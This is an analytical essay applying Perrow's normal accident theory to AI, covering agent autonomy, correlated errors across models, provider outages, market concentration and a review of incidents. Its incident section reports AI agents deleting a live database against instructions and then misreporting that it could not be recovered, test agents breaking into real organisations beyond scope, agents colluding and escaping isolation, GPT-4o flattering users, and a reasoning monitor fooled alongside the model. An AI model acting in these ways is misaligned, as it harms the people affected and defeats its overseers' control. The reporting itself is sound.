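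If those rates held in real work, auto mode would let through about an eighth as many dangerous commands as the testers did. By the damage formula, total damage would then be the same if people took nearly eight times as long to notice a problem. So whether the change tightens coupling in practice depends on how long users leave their agents alone. Anthropic promotes auto mode partly because it allows longer unattended work, but still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

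### Why programming remains loosely coupled

The best evidence of loose coupling comes from programming. Nearly half of the agent actions in Anthropic's sample were in software engineering, where a mistake often causes a test to fail within minutes and colleagues can reject a change or revert it after merging. Reid and colleagues call software an exception for this reason. Programs can check much of the output, whereas in a field such as law a qualified person has to judge it. Reassuring averages from programming may therefore be a poor guide to agents in other fields.

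For *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer. Ten months later, output had nearly doubled, and AI had written about 90% of pull requests. The share of changes that developers later reverted fell slightly. In the weeks after merging AI-written code, developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature.

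This is good evidence against a sudden fall in quality, but only indirect evidence about coupling, because the share of reverted changes measures how often people undid something, not how easily they could have. He et al. add that it also misses incidents, code that is hard to maintain, and defects that nobody reverted. The looseness comes from version control and the delay before a change reaches customers, both of which existed before AI.

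The company had meanwhile used up much of its slack. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. The share that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated reviews rose from about 19% to 84%. There are now fewer people to catch a problem that the automated reviewer misses, although they can still revert the change once they find the problem.

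Human review has also declined in public projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. People who ran fleets of agents had a human reviewer for fewer than 30% of their changes, down from about 50% in early 2024. For changes with no sign of AI use, the rate stayed at roughly 80%. When the researchers weighted each contributor equally, the overall gap between AI-written and other changes disappeared, which suggests that a contributor's habits matter more than whether AI wrote a particular change.

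Reverting code also does not undo everything the code has done. If a faulty update charges customers twice, restoring the old version prevents further duplicate charges but does not refund the earlier ones. The programming agent's low coupling score therefore applies only until its code is deployed.

### Agents that repair live systems

Companies that run large websites keep engineers "on call" to respond to failures at any hour. Boris Tane argues that AI agents can now do most of this work and should respond first, calling a person only when they meet something new. He has founded a company based on this idea. There is a good case for it in Perrow's terms, because an outage is already tightly coupled and an agent that starts work at once can save the minutes an engineer would take to wake up.

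Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, agrees that agents will fix many problems, but doubts that they will always recognise when to ask for help. He worries about a failure too complicated for the agents, which they make worse by trying to repair it. People join only after several attempts have failed, and the engineers must then understand both the original fault and everything the agents have changed. They might also have to stop agents from repeating the wrong repair.

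This is Hochstein's prediction, and he doesn't estimate how often it will happen. But his scenario closely matches Three Mile Island, where a reasonable response to the wrong problem made the real one worse. An agent could make several such responses before an engineer starts investigating. The agents' successes would also make the problem harder to fix, because engineers who handle only the rare failures get little practice.

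Some of this danger depends on the design. *POLAR* (2026) describes a system called STRATUS, which divides repairs into small groups of actions and saves the state of the system it is repairing before each group. If a measure of severity gets worse, an "undo agent" reverses that group's actions. This would prevent many failed repairs from piling up, as long as the measure detects the harm and the actions are reversible. Waghmare and Sufi's database experiments show how the second condition can fail. Removing a table that the agent had created made the database look as it had before, but also erased a row that somebody had added in the meantime, which in a shop's database could be a customer's order.

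## What happens when many products depend on one model

An online shop's repair agent can help only while its model is working. If the shop's website and the model run on the same cloud company's computers, one fault can stop both the shop and the agent. The engineers may not discover this connection until they need the agent.

Products that share a model can all get the same wrong answer from it, or all lose access to it. In Perrow's terms, the shared mistake is a problem of complexity, because the model is a common-mode connection between products that seem unrelated. A loss of access also affects the products through that connection, but the harm depends mostly on whether a substitute can take over in time, and Perrow counts a lack of substitutes as tight coupling.

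Suppose a supplier uses one AI product to write its invoices, and a customer uses another firm's product to check them. If both products run on the same foundation model, they may misread a discount in the same way, and the customer then pays the wrong amount without anyone noticing. If the model provider's service fails, both companies notice within minutes, but they can't process invoices until the service returns or somebody takes over the work.

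### Algorithmic monoculture

Researchers call it "algorithmic monoculture" when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) credits Kleinberg and Raghavan with the first formal account, in 2021. They showed that a shared scoring rule can look like the best choice to each decision-maker and still leave everyone worse off than noisier, independent judgements would, because they all make the same mistakes.

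Suppose a screening model wrongly rejects 20% of good job applicants, while a human recruiter wrongly rejects 25%. Each employer does better with the model. But if two employers use the same model, they both reject the same 20% of good applicants, whereas two independent recruiters would both reject only 0.25² = 6.25%.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) simulated a hiring market with real CVs and job descriptions. Each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 firms ranked people at random, about 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰) would get no interview. When each firm used a language model chosen at random, about 20% got none. If every firm used the same model and it ranked people consistently, they would all interview the same quarter and 75% would get none. Some of these rejections are legitimate, since all the firms were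 filling the same job and some applicants didn't suit it.

Peng and Garg argued in 2024 that monoculture can help applicants on average, because firms fill about as many jobs as before and applicants the shared model rates highly get several offers to choose from. The people the model misjudges are worse off. No employer can see this happening because each sees only its own rejections, which makes the connection between employers complex in Perrow's sense.

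### How often different models make the same mistake

Companies can defend against this by using different models, but only if those models make different mistakes. Several research teams have measured whether they do.

Kim and colleagues compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

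More recent models show a similar pattern. *FinGREAT* (Mehra, Routledge and colleagues, 2026) tested 44 models on classifying 483 passages from company accounts. The two most accurate, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, come from rival companies and each made 35 errors. If those errors had been independent, the two models would have shared about 2.5 of them (35 × 35/483), but they shared 27. An invoice checker built on one of these models would be a poor safeguard against the other's mistakes, at least for this kind of text.

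Different models also make similar errors in forecasting. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 questions about events whose outcomes were already known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the errors rise and fall together perfectly. Spiro cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. Spiro found no sign that the models' biases had spread to human forecasters after ChatGPT launched, but the test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the estimated size.

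The main objection to such figures is that some questions are hard, so models may miss the same ones independently, just as two doctors who have never met may both miss a rare disease. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) re-analysed the leaderboard data with a method from exam scoring that estimates each question's difficulty and each model's ability. Much of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

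However, researchers using this method have to infer a question's difficulty from how many models get it wrong. When Jo and colleagues included only OpenAI's models, the models' excess agreement almost vanished, because weaknesses they all shared made questions look hard. The excess agreement returned as the researchers added other companies' models. Jo and colleagues conclude that the amount of monoculture depends on the analyst's choice of baseline, and that the data can't settle which explanation is right.

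For the customer with the invoice checker, how much the two products' errors overlap matters more than why. If both products miss the same error, the customer overpays whether the invoice was unusually hard or the models had similar training. The reason matters when the customer considers changing supplier, because a model with different training will help if similar training caused the miss, but probably not if the invoice is too hard for every model.

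*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measured how often every available model fails on the same question. The mathematics test used 67 models from 21 providers, and the other tests used fewer.

| Task | Questions that every model got wrong |
|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 17 of 330 (5.2%) |
| Hard programming problems | 5 of 63 (7.9%) |
| Graduate science, in the model's own words | 10 of 79 (12.7%) |
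| The same science questions, multiple choice | 0 of 79 |

A company can't avoid these failures by switching among the models or letting them vote, because none of them has the right answer. The last two rows also suggest that multiple-choice tests make models look more independent than they are, because with dozens of models and only a few options, at least one model will usually guess correctly. Most business tasks have no list of options, so the rows above the last one are the better guide. The counts are small, though, and an error in the answer key could also make it look as if every model got a question wrong.

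Extra copies of one model add very little. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) tested small open models on questions with two options. The correlation between errors was 0.68 for copies of the same model and 0.40 for different models. *N* forecasters whose errors have a correlation of *ρ* are worth about *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. Ten copies of one model are therefore worth 1.4 independent forecasters, and ten different models are worth 2.2. Even an unlimited number of copies would be worth only 1/0.68, or about 1.5.

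Begin and colleagues traced part of the problem to a standard stage of training in which models learn which of two answers people prefer. In one family of models, this stage alone raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80. The questions were about popular misconceptions, which may have inflated all of these figures.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports a more practical test, in which 12 models wrote solutions to 224 programming problems and several solutions then voted on each result. With five solutions, voting raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain it would have given if the solutions had failed independently. When all the solutions came from one model, that share fell below 30%. Using different models helped, but less than the number of models would suggest.

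A provider's name is a weak guide to which models differ. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models by compressing their answers to open-ended questions. When a program compresses two texts together, texts with similar patterns take up less space than texts with different patterns. On ten separate tests, the pairs of models with the most distinct patterns agreed on wrong answers more often than chance, but their excess agreement was about half that of the most similar pairs (0.086 against 0.167, where 0 is chance). Similarity in the meaning of the open-ended answers made almost no difference to this agreement. A company choosing a second model could run a similar comparison, but a test on its own past cases would be more informative.

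### The common-cause formula

Reliability engineers had to deal with shared failures long before language models existed. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, programmers working independently wrote 27 versions of a program to the same specification. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Engineers account for shared failures with the beta factor, *β*, the fraction of a component's failures that have a common cause. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) applies the beta factor to AI systems that check other AI systems.

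Suppose two products each fail once in 1,000 uses, so *p* = 0.001. If their failures are independent, they fail together with probability *p*², or once in a million uses. If a share *β* of the failures has a common cause, the probability is approximately

*βp* + ((1 − *β*)*p*)².

The first term covers failures with a common cause, and the second covers separate failures that coincide. With *β* = 0.1, the first term is 0.0001 and the second is 0.00000081. The products fail together about once in 10,000 uses, a hundred times as often as they would if their failures were independent.

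| Share of failures with a common cause | Joint failures per million uses |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 |
| 1% | 11 |
| 10% | 101 |
| 50% | 500 |
| 90% | 900 |

Even a small common cause accounts for most joint failures. If both products become ten times more reliable, independent joint failures become a hundred times rarer, but those with a common cause become only ten times rarer. Adding a third product with the same common cause hardly helps. Three independent products would fail together once in a billion uses, while three that share the cause would still do so about once in 10,000. Ghanem and Al-Bander prove that no number of checkers can push the joint failure rate below the rate of the common cause.

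Nobody knows the right value of *β* for most AI products. Ghanem and Al-Bander assume, rather than measure, a value of 90% for a checker from the same model family as the system it checks. In the accounting test by Mehra and colleagues, the formula fits the 27 shared errors if *β* is about 77%, even though the two models come from different companies. That estimate counts shared errors caused by difficult or ambiguous passages, so it probably overstates what the models themselves have in common.

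The formula also assumes that both products handle the same case, as the invoice writer and the invoice checker do. A shop and a hospital that share a model seldom handle the same case. One of the model's blind spots may cause errors in both, but in different weeks and with different consequences. They fail at the same time if the provider changes the model for everyone, or if one event, such as a misleading news report, reaches many products at once.

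### Outages in 2025 and 2026

Outages are easier to observe than shared mistakes. The longest ones in 2025 were on 10 June, when many ChatGPT users got errors for more than ten hours, and on 20 October, when a fault in Amazon's cloud computing centres in northern Virginia disrupted many websites and apps for about 15 hours.

Rival AI services can share a supplier. On 18 November 2025, Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, distributed a faulty file across its network. Both ChatGPT and Claude became hard to reach, although their models had not failed. Most traffic was flowing again after about three hours. A business that had paid for both services in case one failed would have found that their websites, at least, both depended on Cloudflare.

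More recent outages have often been shorter. IsAIDownNow, a website that tracks AI services and quotes the providers' status pages, recorded at least five in the second half of November 2026.

| Date | Service | Duration | What had errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 November | Claude | 23 minutes | Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, the most advanced models |
| 23 November | Claude | 1 hour 18 minutes | All the current models |
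| 23 November | ChatGPT | 49 minutes | GPT-6 conversations on paid plans |
| 25 November | ChatGPT | 4 hours 24 minutes | Conversations, the coding agent and the workplace product |
| 30 November | ChatGPT | 52 minutes | Conversations, voice and the workplace product |

These were periods of "elevated errors", so some requests still succeeded. Their reach varied more than the table shows. According to IsAIDownNow's *Claude problems on 23 November 2026* (2026), the fault that day affected Anthropic's apps, its programming agent and the API through which other companies' products use its models. Switching from one Claude model to another would not have protected a business. According to IsAIDownNow's *ChatGPT problems on 23 November 2026* (2026), the ChatGPT fault began more than four and a half hours after the Claude fault ended, so a business that could switch between the two companies could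 have avoided both.

The longest of the five outages, in IsAIDownNow's record for 25 November, lasted four hours. Duration alone doesn't determine how tight the coupling is. A four-hour outage would hardly matter to a manufacturer that translates manuals overnight, but an online shop that relies on an AI agent to repair its site could lose four hours of orders if the site failed at the same time and no engineer was available.

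Status pages record when a service failed but not what its customers did. People who use a chatbot directly can wait or open a rival's website. Customers of a product built on the model can't switch the model behind it, and they may not know which provider it depends on. Only the company that built the product can switch, and it must have prepared in advance.

Customers' plans to switch providers during a failure can also connect providers whose systems have no direct link. Suppose one provider handles 40% of all requests and another handles 30%. If the first fails and half of its traffic moves to the second, the second provider's load rises by two-thirds within minutes, and it may slow down or fail as well.

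### The US order of 12 June 2026

In June 2026 businesses lost access to two models because of a government order rather than a technical fault. AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) reports that the Trump administration sent Anthropic the order on a Friday afternoon, citing unspecified national security concerns. By that evening the company had withdrawn Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It restored them 19 days later, on 1 July, so the interruption lasted about a hundred times as long as the longest of the November outages.

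The US order prohibited access by foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Joseph Chen's *Anthropic is complying with a government order* (2026), a report for the technology newspaper DIGITIMES. But Anthropic disabled the models for everyone, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026). Presumably it had no quick way to check each user's nationality. Because all customers shared one service, a restriction on some of them led to a loss of access for everyone.

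The withdrawal is close to a natural experiment, because an outside decision removed the models without warning while the rest of the market carried on. The reports from those two days cover the order and Anthropic's objections, but not how many businesses depended on the models or how fast those businesses switched.

It was probably a mild test. Anthropic had released Fable 5 widely only that week, and it had tightly limited access to Mythos 5 for fear that it would be used in cyberattacks. Few companies could have rebuilt their work around either model in a few days. The order also left Anthropic's older models available, so most customers could return to what they had used the week before. A company that had already dismissed staff or promised its customers something that only Fable 5 could do would have been in more trouble, but it would have had to do so within days of the release.

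The episode is better evidence about warning time. Customers had a few hours' warning at most, and nobody could tell them how long the interruption would last. Such an interruption is harder to plan for than a technical fault, which engineers usually expect to fix the same day. The same order would have been a much harsher test if it had come a year after a model's release. So would an order covering the best models of every American provider, because a second American supplier would not have helped.

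### Concentration and the cost of switching

A few companies receive most of what businesses spend on access to language models. Menlo Ventures, an investment firm with a stake in Anthropic, estimated in December 2025 that Anthropic received 40% of this spending, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. Economists often measure concentration by adding the squares of the market shares. Here the sum is about 0.28 (0.40² + 0.27² + 0.21²), as it would be in a market with between three and four equal suppliers. American competition authorities consider a market highly concentrated above 0.18.

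This index measures how customers divide their spending, not whether they could change supplier. Customers may be less exposed with three suppliers they can swap within a minute than with 30 that have two-year contracts and incompatible software. Concentration determines how many products a failure affects, but in Perrow's terms, each product is more tightly coupled to its provider the harder that provider is to replace.

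Simple text tasks are fairly easy to move between models. Chen, who studied 67 models, reports that businesses now spread their work over hundreds of models from dozens of providers, often through a routing service that chooses a model for each request. Chen's experiments used models from 21 providers through one such service and cost about $270. A routing service can also redirect requests automatically when a provider fails. But the service is another common-mode connection, because its customers lose access to all the models if it goes down.

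Companies have little reason to use several models regularly if they care only about accuracy. Chen found that combining models rarely beat the single best one. A language model asked to choose the most suitable model for each question chose the same one every time. A company that looks only at accuracy will therefore tend to send everything to one provider, and its connection to a second provider may go untested for months. Differences in price and speed are better reasons to use several models, and regular use also keeps the alternatives in working order.

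Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, offer a different kind of backup, because a provider's outage can't stop a copy on the company's own computers. Their quality is usually lower. In the accounting test by Mehra and colleagues, the best open-weight models small enough to run locally got 84.1% of passages right, compared with 92.8% for the leading commercial models, which means 77 errors in 483 passages instead of 35. That many errors might be acceptable for an afternoon if an accountant checks the results, but not for 19 days without that check.

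The backup also needs its own instructions and tests. In the same research, models first had to find and label passages in long documents, and later had to label the same passages on their own. One open-weight model changed 22% of its labels and another changed 59%. If a change in the task's setup can alter so many answers, a company can't assume that instructions refined for one model will work equally well for another.

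Switching is hardest for agents. A replacement agent has to use the same tools with the same permissions. If it takes over a half-finished task, it must also work out which payments or messages the first agent has already sent. The company's contracts, privacy checks and staff training may all refer to the original provider too. Switching takes little effort if the company has prepared in advance, but it can take weeks if the company starts on the day of the outage.

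Preparing for outages also conflicts with guarding against shared mistakes. A backup model that behaves just like the original is easy to switch to but will repeat the original's mistakes, while a very different one is more likely to catch them but needs more testing before it can take over. If leading models are becoming more alike, as Kim and colleagues' results suggest, companies will find it easier to switch models during an outage but harder to find one that can independently check the original's work.

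### What financial authorities say

Financial regulators have considered shared suppliers in more detail than most other regulators, because one bank's failure can spread to others. In November 2024, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national authorities, listed dependence on a few outside suppliers among the main risks of AI. It listed separately the risk that firms using the same models and data could behave alike and buy or sell at the same time.

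The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee made the same distinction in April 2025. It warned that a weakness in a widely used model could lead many firms to misjudge the same risk and lend too much as a result. It also warned about disruption at a supplier that many firms rely on, especially if they could not quickly switch to another.

These are warnings about what could happen, and neither body reported that AI had caused a financial crisis. A survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority provides some evidence of growing dependence. In 2024, outside suppliers provided about a third of the AI applications in British financial firms, up from 17% in 2022. The three most commonly named model suppliers accounted for 44% of all those named, up from 18%. These figures cover all kinds of AI, so they are only a rough guide to foundation models.

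A shared model can do more damage in finance than in most industries because financial firms react to one another's decisions. A thousand shops that get the same wrong answer about a delivery each end up with their own unhappy customer. But when a thousand funds sell because of the same wrong valuation, they lower the price, which may lead other funds to sell too. The shared mistake then starts an interaction between firms, and the market as a whole becomes more tightly coupled.

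### Perrow's later argument about concentration

Perrow came to see concentration as a danger in its own right. In *The Next Catastrophe* (2007), he argued that the United States should "reduce the size of targets", according to the Times Higher Education review *A web of disasters waiting to occur* (2007). He meant concentrations of people, hazardous materials, and control over services such as electricity and communications. A large target suffers more damage whether the cause is a storm, an accident or an attack. One of his examples was the 2003 blackout, when failures at a single company in Ohio helped cut power to 50 million people. Another was the threat of computer viruses to everyone who depended on the Microsoft "monoculture".

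The book disappointed the reviewer, partly because it didn't explain why economic power was becoming more concentrated. Perrow partly explained this in his 2012 essay, with examples from American history. Hundreds of railway companies had merged into four by 1910, and the survivors bought up regional lines that were sometimes safer and more efficient. After the Depression, the law separated ordinary banking from riskier investment business. Firms could combine the two again from 1999, and in the 2008 crisis losses spread through a more tightly coupled system. Perrow did not call that crisis a normal accident, because many people had warned of the danger and firms had ignored them.

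In his essay, Perrow connected concentration with both axes of the chart. A modular system consists of separate units, so a failure in one need not spread to the rest, and engineers can test each unit by itself. He argued that modularity reduces interactive complexity and loosens coupling, while large integrated systems are more interactively complex and more tightly coupled.

The argument applies to foundation models, but counting companies is a poor way to measure how modular the market is. A thousand products may run on five models, and those models may depend on three cloud companies. Philadelphia's small textile firms would likewise have lost much of their advantage over New England's giant mills if they had all drawn power from one waterwheel.

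Concentration also lets one repair help everyone, an advantage that Perrow's argument tends to understate. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic deployed a fix 18 minutes after it began investigating, and its customers did not each have to find the fault themselves. A large provider can also afford specialists whom a small firm could not hire. Concentration may well make failures rarer and shorter while making each one affect more products. Whether that is a good trade depends on how bad the widest failure could be, and a low average number of outages is weak evidence about that.

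### Whether the dependence is tightening

Coupling to a single model is tightening for agents and live services, and probably loosening for simple text tasks. A company that uses a model to summarise documents has more alternatives than it had in 2023, and a routing service can switch between them in seconds. The company is therefore less tightly coupled to any one provider, even if the market is just as concentrated.

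An agent that handles payments, repairs or customer accounts is harder to replace, for the reasons above. Companies are giving such agents more of their work and losing the people who could take it over. Developers at the software company that doubled its output with AI could still write code by hand during an outage, but they could hardly work as fast. No outage on record has tested that kind of dependence across a whole provider for more than a day.

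The evidence on shared mistakes is less certain. Kim and colleagues found that better models err more alike, which would make complexity rise as models improve, but Jo and colleagues showed that such results depend greatly on how researchers treat hard questions. Better models also make fewer mistakes in total. If each product's failure rate falls from one in 1,000 to one in 5,000 while the proportion of failures that are shared rises from 10% to 50%, the common-cause formula gives a joint failure rate of about one in 10,000 in both cases. People would see far fewer errors in each product, but a second product would catch only half of those that remained.

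## Whether recent AI incidents were normal accidents

If Perrow's chart applies to AI, systems in its complex and tightly coupled corner should eventually have the kind of accident he described. AI companies have published accounts of several serious failures since April 2025, and four questions help to compare them with his theory:

1. Did several failures interact?
2. Was the interaction one that nobody who designed or ran the system had anticipated?
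3. Were people unable to understand it while they could still have limited the damage?
4. Did tight coupling prevent them from recovering in time?

The first two questions come from Perrow's definition of a system accident, and the other two from his explanation of why such accidents escalate. On his account, the answer to all four is yes for Three Mile Island. If the answer is yes only to the first two, the event is the kind of surprise that universities routinely handle.

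### The update that made ChatGPT flatter its users

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

Models like this learn partly from reward signals, which are scores for qualities such as correctness and safety. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving the model's memory and fresher data. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), each change had looked beneficial by itself, but the company believes that together they weakened the main signal that had been limiting flattery.

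None of OpenAI's pre-launch tests specifically measured flattery. The company had tried the new version on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. But the new signal had trained the model to win users' approval, so this test was likely to go well. OpenAI launched the model even though some expert testers said it felt slightly off.

Several changes therefore interacted in a way OpenAI did not anticipate, although its staff had discussed the risk of flattery in GPT-4o for some time. The changes may not count as failures, because each one apparently did what OpenAI wanted. But Perrow includes design among the things that can fail, and the balance of the signals was a design mistake.

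GPT-4o's sycophancy was easy to see, and by Sunday 27 April OpenAI knew something was wrong, but the cause took longer to establish. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. OpenAI published its account of several interacting changes three days later.

OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that Sunday night, then spent about 24 hours restoring the earlier version. The company did not have to find the answer within minutes. If we define the system as ChatGPT, this was an unexpected interaction in a loosely coupled system, so it was not a normal accident. Users who had already acted on the model's bad advice could not reverse their decisions as easily.

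### Three faults in Claude at once

In August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude began to complain that its answers had become worse or less consistent. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that this looked like ordinary variation at first. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* lists three faults behind the complaints: some requests went to the wrong servers, some answers contained odd characters or broken code, and the system picked lower-quality responses more often than it should have.

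The faults overlapped in time. According to the company log quoted in *Anthropic status* (Willison, 2025), one fault affected a small percentage of requests to Sonnet 4 from 5 August to 4 September, and its effect grew from 29 August. Another affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5 from 26 August to 5 September. For about ten days, a Sonnet 4 user could have run into either. Perrow's chemical plant operators had similar trouble when a failed heat exchanger gave them two sets of symptoms at once.

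But each fault would have spoiled answers on its own, so the faults hid one another more than they interacted. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) reported on 12 September that the company had identified the root causes, more than five weeks after the first fault began. At Three Mile Island, a delay of little more than two hours was enough to ruin the core. Anthropic's delay damaged its reputation for reliability, as Willison noted, but customers could usually retry a bad answer or use another model.

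In this incident, three components failed at once, and the failures were hard to diagnose but slow to do damage. It may not have been an accident in Perrow's sense, because the service as a whole kept running.

### The deleted database

In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with an AI agent from the software company Replit. By Lemkin's account, the agent deleted the app's live database although he had told it to make no changes. It then told him that he could not restore the data, which turned out to be false.

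The Replit database deletion was a component failure accident in a poorly designed product. The agent disobeyed an instruction, and no barrier stood between its experiments and the live data. The result was foreseeable, because even an agent picking permitted actions at random might have deleted the database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded by announcing that the company would separate development databases from live ones, a precaution that software teams had taken for decades.

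The agent's false report is the part of the incident most like Three Mile Island. If Lemkin had believed it, he might have given up on a working backup and lost data he could have recovered.

### Security tests that reached real companies

AI companies test models' hacking skills with "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a model must find a hidden piece of data on a practice network. Anthropic told its models that the network was a simulation with no internet access. But the test machines could reach the internet, and Claude models entered the systems of real organisations. After a review of 141,006 test runs, Anthropic described the first three incidents in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026). It found a fourth in August.

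Irregular, an outside firm, had built all of these tests and also worked for Anthropic's rivals. Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, reports that Google's models entered three companies' systems in May, apparently without retrieving any information. An Irregular spokesperson called Meta's case the "exact same" problem as Anthropic's, according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). OpenAI had a similar case, and Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, reports that Irregular regards the events at all four companies as a single issue. In Perrow's terms, the testing firm was a common-mode connection between competitors.

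Several things had gone wrong together at Anthropic. In its prompts, the company wrongly stated that there was no internet access and did not specify which systems were part of the exercise. Nobody checked every connection beforehand or monitored the logs in real time. In a second assessment in September, Anthropic also concluded that the models tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real, and that they continued the task even when this could cause harm.

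The combination was still not mysterious. Companies isolate hacking tests because a model might attack something real, and checking the connection would have revealed the fault. Nobody was watching at the time, so nobody was baffled. The earliest of Anthropic's incidents dates from January. The company began its review on 23 July and found the first three incidents by the next day. Each run lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, so someone watching could have stopped it.

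These were component failure accidents, and the companies and their contractor had managed a familiar hazard poorly. The failures at the four companies did not cause one another.

A British test suggests that a model's behaviour can cause harm even without a mistaken connection. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the test's intended scope in nine of 43 runs, and that its actions affected real people and organisations.

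One later finding fits Perrow's theory better. Anthropic checked whether its monitors would have caught the incidents. One type, which reads a model's written reasoning after the event, would have missed the most serious case because the reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. The monitor and the model would have failed together, for a reason that a designer could easily overlook. This hidden connection did not contribute to the original accidents, but one like it could contribute to another accident.

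### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several released and unreleased models could find security flaws. It intended to keep most of the agents separate from one another and off the internet. But they all relied on an internal service that supplied software packages and had some internet access, so systems that OpenAI thought were separate were connected. The agents began to cooperate and entered both OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

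OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes several causes that made one another worse. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed among themselves. The agents rarely gave up, and earlier training had rewarded some of them for cheating. Agents also adopted goals from one another's messages without consistently questioning them.

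The strangest interaction involved the scoring. Most of the agents already had the answer they needed, but some had read the test's public documentation, concluded that the scoring would also check how they had found the answer, and told the others. OpenAI's own private version had no such check, so many agents carried on for days for no benefit. Someone drawing a diagram of the system would probably not have thought to link the public documentation to the agents' behavior.

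The answer to the second question is only partly yes, because staff had already seen some of the events involved. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that an internal team noticed both the messages and the forbidden internet access about a month before a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. The staff on call decided the test could continue. OpenAI has since conceded that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

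The response in early July closely resembles the one at Three Mile Island, because in both cases people made a sensible repair to the problem they could see. The agents' activity brought down the shared service on 4 July, and OpenAI opened a security investigation the next day. The team closed a weakness it knew about, rebuilt the service and restarted the tests. The rebuild also deleted the agents' messages, but the leaders of the response did not know about the messages or why they mattered. By 8 July the agents were communicating again.

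The resemblance is weaker for coupling. Unlike a reactor's operators, OpenAI could have stopped its tests at any point without much harm, and nothing required it to restart them in July. The damage did easily outpace the response, since the agents entered Hugging Face's systems around 11 July and OpenAI's next alert came on 19 July.

Hugging Face had fewer options because it could not switch off another company's agents, which spread through its systems over a weekend. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that Hugging Face has improved its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

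*The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* (Archer, 2026) attributes the failure to the models themselves. It argues that the agents were continuing a plan already under way, not rebelling, and that they lacked the ability to step back and ask whether the plan still made sense. Perrow's theory does not depend on whether this is true, but the claim that they lacked this ability is too strong. One of Anthropic's research models did conclude that its target was real and stopped, although it usually carried on when Anthropic reran the episode from earlier points.

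None of the five cases gets a clear yes to all four questions.

| Case | Failures interacted? | Unanticipated? | Baffling at the time? | Coupling prevented recovery? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT update, April 2025 | Yes | Mostly | Partly | No | Unexpected interaction, loosely coupled |
| Claude faults, August–September 2025 | Barely | Yes | Yes | No | Three component failures at once |
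| Replit agent, July 2025 | In an expected order | No | No | No | Component failure accident, poor design |
| Tests built by Irregular, 2026 | In an expected order | No | No | No | Component failure accidents, poor management |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face, 2026 | Yes | Partly | Yes | Only for Hugging Face | Close to a normal accident |

### Accidents with a known fix

*Machine Failing*, a 2024 article on military software, suggests a stricter test. In the last days of the 1991 Gulf War, a Patriot missile battery failed to intercept a missile that killed 28 American soldiers in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. The battery's software lost precision when it ran for a long time without a restart. Specialists knew about the fault and had written a fix, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect soldiers to run the system for so long. The article concludes that this was not a normal accident,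 despite the system's complexity and tight coupling, because people understood the cause and had a fix.

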